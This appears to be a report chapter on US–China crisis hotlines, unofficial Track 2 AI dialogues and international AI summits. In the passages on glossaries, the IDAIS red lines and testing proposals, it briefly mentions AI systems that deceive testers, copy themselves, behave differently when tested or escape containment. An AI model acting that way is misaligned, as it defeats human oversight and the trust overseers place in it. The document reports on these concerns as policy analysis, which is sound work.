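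Both governments promised not to carry out or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets to give their companies a commercial advantage. The promise did not cover ordinary espionage, because neither side intended to give it up. Each also promised to respond promptly when the other asked for help with malicious activity coming from its territory. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how these requests were being handled, and officials could use a hotline when a request stalled.

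The ministers had met three times by December 2016, and the hotline began operating that year. The number of Chinese intrusions also fell. The American security company FireEye, which investigated break-ins at its clients, counted far fewer by mid-2016 than in 2013, but the drop began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The criminal charges, a reorganisation of the Chinese military and greater care by the hackers could all explain part of the decline, so the agreement accounts for only part of it.

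The Trump administration replaced the arrangement with a broader dialogue on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which met once, in October 2017. By November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, was publicly accusing China of breaking the 2015 commitment. Beijing denied it. Neither government is known to have used the hotline to resolve a serious incident. The hotline depended on officials routinely exchanging requests and answers, and was of little use once those officials had stopped meeting.

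### The nuclear consultation of November 2023

The nuclear channel was the least developed. Mallory Stewart, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, met Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, in Washington on 6 November 2023. The talks had no founding agreement, fixed schedule or permanent working groups, and the only public evidence of what was discussed is two short readouts.

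The Americans asked for more openness about China's growing arsenal and proposed practical steps to reduce risk, such as notifying each other of missile launches. In the following months they complained that China had not given a substantive reply. The Americans wanted information about China's arsenal more than China wanted information about theirs. At the time, the Pentagon estimated that China had more than 500 warheads, compared with roughly 3,700 in the American stockpile. China argues that the countries with the largest arsenals should reduce them first. A country with a smaller force also has more to lose by disclosing where its weapons are.

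China called off the next round of talks in July 2024 but continued to engage on nuclear issues. That September, it gave the United States some notice before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, and the Pentagon welcomed the notice. The Lima statement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons followed in November.

A successor may be coming. On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and declared that their countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", according to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The declaration names no date, officials or agenda. It also covers the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries, which the three may agree on more easily than their own arsenals.

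### What China stopped, and the reasons it gave

Between August 2022 and July 2024 China closed or refused parts of these channels three times.

| Date | What China stopped or refused | China's stated reason | American response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2022 | Talks between theatre commanders, defence policy talks and MMCA meetings | Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan on 2–3 August | The White House called the decision irresponsible |
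| 4 February 2023 | A call between the defence chiefs | The US had shot down a Chinese balloon, which did not create a proper atmosphere for talks | The Pentagon said open lines matter most at such moments |
| 17 July 2024 | A new round of talks on arms control | US arms sales to Taiwan | The State Department said China was following Russia in tying arms control to other disputes |

In 2022 China cancelled the meetings held under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) but did not end the agreement, which it could have done with three months' notice. This left it able to resume the meetings under the existing text.

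The Pentagon asked for the 2023 call immediately after an American fighter had shot the balloon down off South Carolina. A conversation could still have prevented a misunderstanding about what each side would do next, but it could no longer affect the decision to fire. China's defence ministry explained its refusal five days later, saying that Washington had acted irresponsibly and had used force against what China called a civilian airship.

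The break continued after the anger about the balloon had faded. In March 2023 China appointed Li Shangfu as defence minister, although the United States had sanctioned him in 2018 over purchases of Russian weapons. That June, Beijing refused a formal meeting between Li and the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, citing the sanctions. China dismissed Li in October, which removed the obstacle without either government having to give way.

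Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts when they met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023, and their officials took five months to carry this out. The top uniformed officers spoke in December, defence policy officials met in January, and the MMCA delegations met in Hawaii in April 2024. Later that month Austin spoke by video with the new defence minister, Dong Jun. Robertson (2024), in *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*, describes that call as one of many conversations in which American officials tried to improve the relationship.

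China's suspension in July 2024 left these military contacts open. Senior commanders responsible for the western Pacific held their first call in September, and defence policy officials met in Beijing the same month. But in November Dong declined to meet Austin in Laos, again because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

### Why do the calls go unanswered?

American officials see the unanswered calls as a failure of hotlines that both sides set up for emergencies. Kurt Campbell, who ran Asia policy in Biden's White House, complained in 2021 that the hotlines had rung endlessly in empty rooms. In the American view, either military could misjudge the other at any time, so the two sides should keep using the hotlines to correct mistakes even during political disputes.

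American officials who have dealt with Beijing report hearing a different argument from Chinese officials, who compare a crisis link to a seat belt for a speeding driver. They argue that American pilots may fly closer to China if they and their commanders believe a phone call can contain any accident. Li Shangfu made a related point publicly in June 2023, when he asked why these incidents all happened near China and never near other countries. He said foreign warships and aircraft should stay away to prevent them.

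Both arguments can be true, since a link could reduce the harm from each accident while making accidents more frequent. The record only partly supports either.

The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky or coercive Chinese intercepts of American aircraft between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023, more than in the previous ten years. It reported fewer after the presidents met in November 2023. The timing doesn't quite fit the idea that open channels make encounters safer, because the rise began almost a year before Pelosi's visit, while the MMCA was still meeting, and the fall began before MMCA meetings resumed. More likely, Chinese leaders decided first to put pressure on American patrols and later to relax it, and closed and reopened the channels for similar reasons. The count is also the Pentagon's own and depends on which intercepts it classes as risky.

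The Chinese argument fits the evidence less well. If working links encouraged the Americans to take risks, one would expect them to show some restraint once China cut those links. But two American cruisers sailed through the Taiwan Strait on 28 August 2022, just over three weeks after the cancellations, and surveillance flights continued throughout the break. China also opened a defence hotline with Japan in March 2023, and Li used it in May, a few weeks before he spoke about foreign patrols. Beijing can hardly think, then, that such links are dangerous in principle. It may think they are dangerous with the United States, whose forces operate near China much more often than Japan's do, but nobody has shown that American patrols depend on a telephone link.

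A better explanation is that China suspends talks as a political signal. Each suspension followed an American action that China had condemned, usually over Taiwan, and China chose which talks to suspend. It cancelled the MMCA meetings in August 2022, but its defence minister, Wei Fenghe, still met Austin in Cambodia that November. In July 2024 it stopped the arms control talks, which mattered more to Washington, and kept the military ones. Cancelling a meeting is a convenient form of protest because it does China little harm and is easy to reverse. It has not been very effective, since the United States went on selling arms to Taiwan.

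The United States also suspends contacts in protest. The George W. Bush administration cut back military contacts after the 2001 collision. In February 2023, Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a visit to Beijing because of the balloon, the day before the Pentagon asked for its call. But unlike China, the United States has generally tried to exempt emergency communications from such protests.

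Signalling does not explain every silence, though. In 2001 Chinese officials seem to have been unable to speak until their leaders had settled on an account of the collision. An officer who answers too early may say something the leadership later contradicts, and this risk is greatest in the first hours, when a call would be most useful. Authorising officers in advance to say "we have received your message and are checking" might help with this problem, whereas a better telephone would not.

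China does answer calls when it wants the information. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared a US attack. General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, called his counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to say that none was coming, and they spoke again in January 2021. Milley later told the Senate that the purpose was to calm the situation. These calls were planned, the two officers already knew each other, and Milley was offering reassurance. In February 2023, by contrast, the Americans wanted to explain an action that China considered an offence.

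### The military memorandum of 2026

During the Washington summit of September 2026, Xi called for regular talks between the two armed forces, according to Geo News's *Xi calls for regular military dialogue with US to prevent crisis* (2026). Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) says that the military memorandum promised at the summit would follow "as soon as possible". It lists this promise below the eight numbered results, beside continued cooperation in the search for the remains of missing American servicemen. The telephone link of 2008 also came with an agreement that opened Chinese military archives to that search. Help with the search gives Washington something it values while Beijing gives up little of strategic importance, which may be why such help accompanies military agreements.

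A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Cynthia Carras, who heads the Pentagon's office for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, met Senior Colonel Wang Wei, the deputy head of a bureau in the Chinese military's office for international cooperation. They discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly, according to the American account in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). In *Chinese and U.S. Defense Establishments Maintain Coordination on Dialogues at Different Levels* (2026), from China's Ministry of National Defense, the spokesperson Chen Xi also mentions better communication, but begins with carrying out what the presidents had agreed and ends with managing differences properly. The old disagreement is still visible in the two accounts, since the American one focuses on how to make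 contact while the Chinese one focuses on the relationship that contact should be part of.

Chen called this the group's fourth meeting, while the Americans describe the group as annual. It first met in October 2020, by video. If Chen's count starts there, the group has met in about half of the years since it began.

The two sides hoped to finish the memorandum before the Shenzhen summit. By mid-November, disagreements within the US administration were slowing the negotiations, according to South China Morning Post sources cited by the Russian business magazine Profile in *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026). Xinhua's English account of the summit on 19 November mentions an "action plan" for the wider relationship but no military memorandum. As of early December, neither government is known to have announced a signature. The text is not public, so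 it is unclear whether the memorandum would require either side to answer a call or leave this voluntary, as the 2015 procedure does.

### What the lasting channels have in common

Godek and Elmgren argue in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that US–China dialogues last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides gain something practical. They want an AI mechanism modelled partly on the MMCA. The MMCA's maritime meetings fit this description well. Both countries have pilots and sailors who could die in a collision, and the officers can discuss distances, signals and rescue without settling who owns which waters. The nuclear consultation had a broad subject and no schedule, and China doubted that it would benefit.

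The cyber dialogue is a harder case because it lapsed despite having a regular schedule and a fairly narrow subject. Regular meetings continue only while both governments see a reason to attend, and China's main reason was probably that the dialogue made sanctions less likely. That benefit was largely a one-off, and the next American administration had its own plans for the relationship.

The MMCA and the telephone link also each rest on a signed agreement between the two defence ministries, whereas the cyber commitments rested on parallel announcements by two presidents and the nuclear consultation on an invitation. With a signed text, officials can resume after a break without renegotiating the channel, and a new administration inherits an obligation that lasts unless it decides to end it. In both channels, people fairly far below the political leadership also do the routine work. Presidents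 had to approve the reopening in 2023, but the officers who met in Hawaii five months later already had an agenda, a set of rules to review and a procedure that was 26 years old.

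## Which unofficial dialogues bring experts from the two sides together?

Unofficial dialogues on AI continued while China was suspending military and nuclear talks with the United States. Five have a public record. The best documented is between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), with fourteen rounds between October 2019 and June 2026 (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*). The U.S. and Chinese governments have held two confirmed sessions on AI since 2019.

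| Dialogue | Conveners | Began | Funders | Meetings | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and national security | Brookings; Tsinghua CISS | October 2019 | Berggruen Institute; Minderoo Foundation | 14 by June 2026 | Parallel glossaries; separate reports |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) | Four scientists; Safe AI Forum | October 2023 | Berggruen Institute helped to host one session | 5 by June 2026 | A joint statement from each session |
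| Digital economy | National Committee on US–China Relations; China-U.S. Green Fund | About 2018, if yearly | Not stated | 8 by October 2025 | Joint recommendations |
| Military AI | Not stated | About 2018 | Not stated | Not stated; one in Thailand in May 2024 | Draft standards, discussed in the press |
| Track 1.5 | Chinese bodies, with the Asia Society | 2023 | Not stated | 3 by August 2026 | Proposals, summarised in state media |

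### Brookings and Tsinghua

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue deals mainly with AI in weapons and military decisions. The teams meet about twice a year, usually in a neutral country. The Americans include former officials such as Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden and introduced the dialogue's work at a Brookings (2025) event. Most of the Chinese participants are university scholars, and some come from military institutions.

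By April 2024 the teams had agreed that weapons that use AI should comply with the laws of war and remain under appropriate human oversight, and that a human must make the final decision to use a nuclear weapon. Kahl and Ryan Hass set out these principles in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The teams had also realised that they often used the same words for different things, so they decided to write a glossary.

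Each side wrote its own definitions, drawing on its government's documents where it could, and the two sets appeared in parallel. This avoided negotiating every word, but the work was still slow. By February 2023, the Chinese team had proposed 64 terms and the American team 42, and they had worked out joint interpretations of 25, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Report* (2024) on the dialogue. They discussed the first six at the ninth round, in Munich a year later, and the glossaries came out in August 2024. At the twelfth round, again in Munich, the teams proposed 20 terms about risk and defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The Americans added a tenth, "loss of control", in January 2026.

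CISS runs a similar dialogue with Europeans. It held four meetings in 2024 and 2025 with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026). In February 2026 it met Brookings and the Centre in Munich, and discussed the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals with each.

### The same words with different meanings

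Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) uses the Pentagon's definition of an "autonomous weapon", which is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", even if a person is watching and can override it. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) instead follows a paper that China submitted to the United Nations in 2022, which divides such weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has at least five features: it is lethal, it runs its whole mission without human involvement, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns in ways that people cannot predict.

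Hardly any weapon that an army would want to buy has all five characteristics. A drone that picks its own targets but can be recalled is autonomous in the American sense, but it falls outside the Chinese category of unacceptable weapons. If the two governments announced a ban on "unacceptable autonomous weapons", an American reader might think it covered this drone, while China could keep building it.

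The Chinese entry on "meaningful human control" is in one respect stricter than the American one. The American entry, taken from two scholars, requires that operators make informed and conscious decisions about using the weapon, that they know enough to judge whether the attack is lawful, and that designers and trainers have made sure people can control it. An operator could arguably meet all three requirements before launch and then let the weapon find its target. In the Chinese entry, the scholars understand the phrase to mean that humans confirm the critical steps, including the target and the strike itself. They warn, however, that it is not an official military term, and their definition does not bind the Chinese military. The Pentagon also prefers a different phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". Anyone applying Bessent's reported understanding on humans in military decisions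 would first need to settle which of such meanings it uses.

The newest entry, "loss of control", matters most for the AI incident channel. In the American glossary, it means that people can no longer direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it deceives them or copies itself. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) finds no established definition in Chinese writing on AI and proposes a broader one for the Chinese term, *shikong* (失控). This definition covers systems that people cannot effectively oversee and systems that fail to work towards the goals people intended. It also draws on a Chinese government framework to include the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons to extremists.

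If a chatbot followed a terrorist's instructions and helped to design a pathogen, Americans would usually call this misuse, because the system did what its user asked. Under the Chinese entry it is a loss of control, because society has lost control of the knowledge. The false report that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship could also count as a loss of control under the Chinese wording, since the chatbot failed to do its job. It would not count under the American wording, because users could still correct the chatbot or switch it off. If the two countries agreed to report "loss-of-control incidents", duty officers in Washington and Beijing would therefore have different lists of what to report.

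In the Chinese entry, the military lawyer Li Qiang suggests applying to AI systems the two tests that international lawyers use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. The American entry has no equivalent proposal. A state has "overall control" of a group if it helps plan the group's operations as well as funding or equipping it, but "effective control" of a particular act only if it ordered that act. If a military AI agent did something nobody had ordered, its government could then still be in control under the "overall control" test but not under the "effective control" test.

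### What the AI scientists have asked for

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together computer scientists, along with some governance experts and company executives. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley founded the series. The Safe AI Forum, which organises the dialogues, began as a project of the American research organisation FAR.AI and became independent in late 2024, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*.

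IDAIS first met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, on 31 October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. The meeting's statement called in general terms for coordinated research and regulation. The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced a more specific statement. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, give substantial help to people designing weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks, deceive its creators, or "unduly" increase its power. Developers and regulators could disagree about what "unduly" means.

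In Venice that September, the participants turned to the institutions that would enforce such limits. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asks states to prepare jointly for AI emergencies, require developers to demonstrate that their systems are safe, and fund research into how to check those claims independently. The next session, in Shanghai in July 2025, addressed evidence that AI systems were already deceiving their testers. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the session's statement called for safety tests before and after release, red lines that outsiders could verify, and research into systems that are safe by design.

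The fifth session, in London in 2026, focused on people who misuse AI. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the signatories warned that within a year, groups with little technical skill would have some of a state's hacking abilities. They urged governments to protect critical infrastructure, strengthen the safeguards on frontier models (the most capable at the time) and get better at testing those models. These requests are close to Bessent's agenda of keeping the most powerful models away from non-state actors. Governments find it easier to agree on restraining criminals than on restraining their own laboratories, so the London requests probably have a better chance of being adopted than the red lines.

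### Trade experts, retired officers and a Track 1.5 meeting

The digital economy dialogue approaches AI from a business perspective. Its eighth round took place in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025, with 16 Chinese and eight American delegates. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former US director of national intelligence, led the Americans, who included investors, an insurance executive and a lobbyist for technology companies. Xu Lin, chairman of the China-U.S. Green Fund, led the Chinese side, which included semiconductor executives and scholars.

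In the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), the delegates recommend that neither country launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure. They want official talks on compatible ways of testing models, which they consider more realistic than uniform standards, and a separate dialogue among leading laboratories and safety experts on loss of control. They also ask for a joint technical group to clarify which exports need a licence. The restriction on cyberattacks would be hard to achieve, because both countries' armed forces and intelligence agencies want to keep the option of such attacks in a war. Compatible testing seems easier to achieve, and Bessent's plan a year later to exchange testing practices is similar.

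The delegates also had trouble with the Chinese word *anquan* (安全), which means both safety and security. A Chinese proposal on AI *anquan* can therefore cover anything from a faulty model to foreign hackers.

The military AI dialogue gave more time to concrete cases. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes it through interviews with retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and an unnamed former senior US official. In one exercise, the participants played two invented countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land. An algorithm error had caused one country's weapon to hit the other's aircraft and kill the pilot, and the country that owned the weapon had to explain what had happened. The participants soon saw that nobody would believe the explanation unless that country could show how it had tested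 the weapon.

According to the former official, this persuaded the Chinese that general principles were not enough. The group then drafted standards for testing military AI, which the Americans hoped to finish in Thailand in May 2024, the same month as the official talks in Geneva. The drafts cover what happens after an accident. Neither country would let foreigners investigate its armed forces, so the group looked for rules that would give each side some confidence that the other would find the cause and keep the weapon out of use until it had fixed the fault.

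The talks were sometimes unpleasant. When the two sides discussed acceptable error rates, a Chinese participant proposed a safety level of 75 per cent, and the Americans asked whether a one-in-four risk of an accident was acceptable. The participant asked in reply whether the loss would be "one dead American". The former official thought the question might have been a joke.

The Track 1.5 dialogue with the Asia Society, which began in 2023, is the hardest to assess. MLex, citing a Chinese state broadcaster, reports that the dialogue has proposed ways to strengthen political, economic, technological and cultural cooperation. Proposals that broad are difficult to trace into policy. The timing of the third round is more suggestive of a possible link to official talks, since it came less than four weeks before the governments' AI session in New York.

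### Two examples outside AI

Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of national science academies, completed the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines in 2021. Scientists from about twenty countries contributed. The guidelines are ten voluntary principles that institutions can write into their own codes of conduct. Under them, researchers and their institutions should consider how others could misuse their work, weigh risks before publishing and train students in biosecurity. China and Pakistan presented the guidelines to members of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. American and Chinese institutions agreed on a single text, a step the AI glossary teams avoided. Agreement was easier because the guidelines cover responsible conduct by scientists and do not require either government to reveal or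 give up anything.

The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, have discussed arms control with Chinese scientists since 1988. The Chinese group has included people who work on nuclear weapons. In 2008 the two sides published a bilingual glossary of about a thousand nuclear terms, a forerunner of the AI glossary. It came twenty years after the meetings began, whereas the Brookings and Tsinghua teams took five years. But nuclear terms change more slowly than AI terms, and an AI glossary that took twenty years would be out of date by the time it was published.

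### How does an idea get from a meeting to a government?

On the American side, ideas from the dialogues reach officials mostly through personal acquaintance. Before the Thailand meeting, the American team met Pentagon officials responsible for policy and new technology, and it planned to meet them again afterwards. The former official told DefenseScoop that people like Shanahan can "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues. An official who finds an idea useful can then put it in a paper for a superior without mentioning where it came from.

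This depends on having old colleagues in office. Kahl served under Biden, and Hass and his colleague R. David Edelman worked in Obama's White House, so they may know fewer of the people who now prepare Bessent's talks. China Focus finds a wider separation in Washington between the experts who join these dialogues and those who brief Congress on AI. The first group relies on private foundations, while the second mostly works at think tanks concerned with competition, funded by government contracts and donors close to the defence industry. There is also no procedure for sending the glossary's definitions to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards. China Focus proposes appointing liaisons to the standards bodies in both countries, which would cost little and require no diplomatic agreement.

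Ideas from the dialogues reach the government more directly in China, because many participants work at institutions that already advise it. The IDAIS scientists also presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second day of the Beijing session. According to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the officials responded with enthusiasm. However, China has not adopted the red lines as a set. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, met Chinese officials privately in July 2025, just after attending the Shanghai session.

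Chinese experts also put ideas to their government in public. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state institution, called for official AI talks to resume, aisafetychina reports. Four months later the presidents agreed to resume them. Zhao may have influenced the decision or known that it was already under discussion.

### Did private talks prepare the Lima statement?

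People involved in these dialogues say the dialogues influenced the governments' first AI talks. A participant in the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop that without Track 2 work, the Biden–Xi summit in November 2023 would probably not have produced results on AI, because officials needed time to become comfortable with such a complicated subject. An article in China-US Focus also credits unofficial dialogues with laying a foundation for official ones. Neither claim is about the November 2024 Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons.

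The case for linking the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue to the presidents' agreement in Lima rests mainly on timing. Hass and Kahl published the dialogue's understanding on nuclear weapons seven months before the presidents adopted much the same principle. They also wrote that the teams had worked discreetly, partly to give their governments confidence in dealing with each other on such questions. Both teams included people who could have passed the idea on to their governments.

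But the American government already held this position. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed it to keeping a human involved in every critical step of a decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France held a similar position, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to follow. Learning that well-connected Chinese experts could accept the principle would have helped American negotiators more than having a think tank suggest it, because it would have made the principle less risky to propose at a summit.

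The Chinese participants are also modest about their role. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao of the Tsinghua team discusses the Geneva talks and Lima but does not credit the dialogue with either. He describes Track 2 as a supplementary channel that can "eventually support official talks". A participant with a good claim to success would have reason to mention it, although one who values discretion might not. Without an account from the officials who negotiated it, one can say only that the dialogue probably made the statement easier to agree on and was not its source.

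### The same university, and often the same people

According to the public participant lists, the first four IDAIS statements carry 106 signatures from 58 people. Of these, 28 signed more than once and six signed all four: Bengio, Yao, Russell, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, and two organisers, Adam Gleave and Fynn Heide. FAR.AI's *International Dialogues on AI Safety* also lists Ya-Qin Zhang as a signatory in Venice, which would make him the seventh, but the IDAIS list does not include him there.

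The Tsinghua team is even more stable. Its 2024 interim report names 17 members and mentions a few more who preferred to stay anonymous. Eleven of the 14 people who wrote the Chinese glossary are among those 17, as are all five who wrote the 2026 collection. The same count isn't possible for the American side, because Brookings thanks its experts in the glossary without naming them.

The dialogues share few participants, though. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, who also joined the digital economy delegation, is the only person on the public lists of two dialogues. The IDAIS scientists, the security scholars and the trade experts are largely separate groups, which is somewhat reassuring for anyone worried that the same few people attend all dozen dialogues. It also means that a scientist who understands how a model deceives its testers may never meet the retired officer who is drafting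 rules for military tests.

The institutions overlap more. Tsinghua has people in all three dialogues that have public lists of participants. Two of the four IDAIS founders came from Tsinghua. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who signed three of the statements, is the founding chair of Tsinghua's CISS. If Beijing told Tsinghua to stop taking part, or Washington barred Americans from working with it, the Brookings dialogue would end, IDAIS would lose two of its founders, and the digital economy group would lose its AI governance specialists. Some of this concentration may be unavoidable, because few Chinese universities have both leading computer scientists and good connections to the government.

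The companies that build the most capable models are mostly missing from these dialogues. On the first four IDAIS signatory lists, the only employee of a leading American developer is a researcher from Anthropic, and nobody from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek or Alibaba signed. The Chinese companies Zhipu, ByteDance and StepFun each sent someone to at least one session. The digital economy delegates asked for AI companies to join future dialogues, but their own delegation lists include no frontier developer.

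### Can the Chinese participants speak for themselves?

Critics doubt that Americans learn much from people who cannot contradict their government, and the Tsinghua lists give them some grounds. Two of the glossary's authors work at the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military institution, and two more are retired senior colonels. The interim report also names a director at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which Western analysts describe as attached to the Ministry of State Security. China Focus notes that Western researchers must consider whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent analysis or a message from the state, which limits the joint projects they can take on.

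American organisers and participants reply that this closeness is part of the meetings' value. A Chinese professor with no official contacts might speak more freely, but nobody in Beijing would hear what the Americans had said. The former official in the Thailand talks assumed someone at every meeting was collecting intelligence but did not mind, because the Americans wanted their views to reach the Chinese government and intelligence reports would get there faster. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports a related argument about official talks from Kyle Chan of Brookings, that approval from the top shows people in China they may engage.

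The reply is convincing if the talks are meant to pass messages and find out what Beijing might accept. It is much weaker if they are meant to reveal what Chinese experts really think, because the published work suggests limits on what those experts can say. Xiao's essay in the 2026 collection criticises Washington for treating AI as a race but makes no comparable criticism of Beijing. The glossary's entry on autonomous weapons repeats the government's position, while its authors give their own understanding of "meaningful human control", for which the military has no official term. Chinese experts seem freer to offer their own views when the government has not yet taken a position, which is a good reason to hold such talks early.

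Delegates can make small concessions in joint texts. In the digital economy agreement, the Chinese delegates accepted that their country's restrictions on rare earth exports could reduce its market share, and the Americans accepted that tariffs and export controls had harmed both economies. Several of the Americans also have interests of their own because they work for companies or consultancies with business in China.

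The doubt matters less for technical questions. If a Chinese laboratory reports that a test catches a deceptive model, an American laboratory can run the same test on its own models, whoever employs the Chinese scientists. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who spoke at the same event as Chan, suggested that the two countries discuss technical questions such as how to test a model that behaves differently when it detects a test, and how to build a closed environment that the model cannot escape.

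## Where else do Western and Chinese officials meet on technology risk?

Apart from the US–China dialogue, Chinese and Western officials meet at international summits, at the United Nations and in talks between China and individual European governments. The United States and China both attend most of the large meetings, but they have seldom signed the same text, and the texts they have both signed commit them to very little. A network of government bodies that test AI models, however, has no Chinese member, and a new AI organisation in Shanghai includes neither the United States nor any EU country.

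### Summits on AI and on its military uses

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 and invited China over the objections of some British politicians. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, attended. China and the United States joined 26 other countries and the EU in declaring that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. On the second day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with leading companies to test models before release.

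The next summit opened in Seoul on 21 May 2024, a week after the American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva. Ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement by ministers, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers promised to work out how capable a model must be before it poses a severe risk, for instance by helping someone to acquire biological weapons or by evading human oversight. China took part in the talks but did not sign, The Independent reported. Other non-Western countries, including India, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, signed the ministerial statement, according to the UK government, though it was more specific than the Bletchley declaration.

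The positions were reversed in Paris in February 2025, when China and about sixty other countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain declined. US Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit against excessive regulation. The British government complained that the text was vague about global governance and avoided the harder questions of national security.

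Both powers endorsed the non-binding declaration from the New Delhi summit of February 2026. Fortune (2026) counted 88 countries and international organisations behind it, and Vikaspedia, an Indian reference site, later gave 91. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) starts from the principle of welfare for all and calls for humanity to share the benefits of AI, terms that few governments would refuse to sign.

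The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on military AI. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a general call for responsible use. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about sixty countries endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action", but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

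| Summit | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 (military AI) | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Signed both texts | Signed neither |
| Seoul, September 2024 (military AI) | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Paris, February 2025 | Declined | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| A Coruña, February 2026 (military AI) | Did not sign | Did not sign |

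In September 2024, China refused to endorse the blueprint, which included human control over nuclear weapons. Two months later, Xi agreed to the Lima statement on the same subject. The wording may explain the difference. The blueprint applied human control to every action critical to "informing" a nuclear decision, which would extend to early warning and planning. The Lima statement did not go that far. China may also have preferred to give this assurance directly to the United States and receive the same assurance in return.

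### The United Nations: a panel, a dialogue and a treaty

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and publish a yearly report. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting open to all 193 member states and to companies, scientists and campaigners.

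The United States opposed the panel when the Assembly appointed its members in February 2026. Its delegate called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and demanded a recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly approved the appointments 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. The Inquirer noted that American allies in Europe and Asia voted the same way as Russia and China. China's delegate asked the panel to treat capacity-building, or helping poorer countries develop and govern AI, as a core issue.

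Washington still sent a working-level official to the Dialogue's first session, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July and attended by more than 60 ministers. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings briefing and meeting summary (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), reports that Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke there about adoption and economic growth. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants in total, with delegations from 163 countries.

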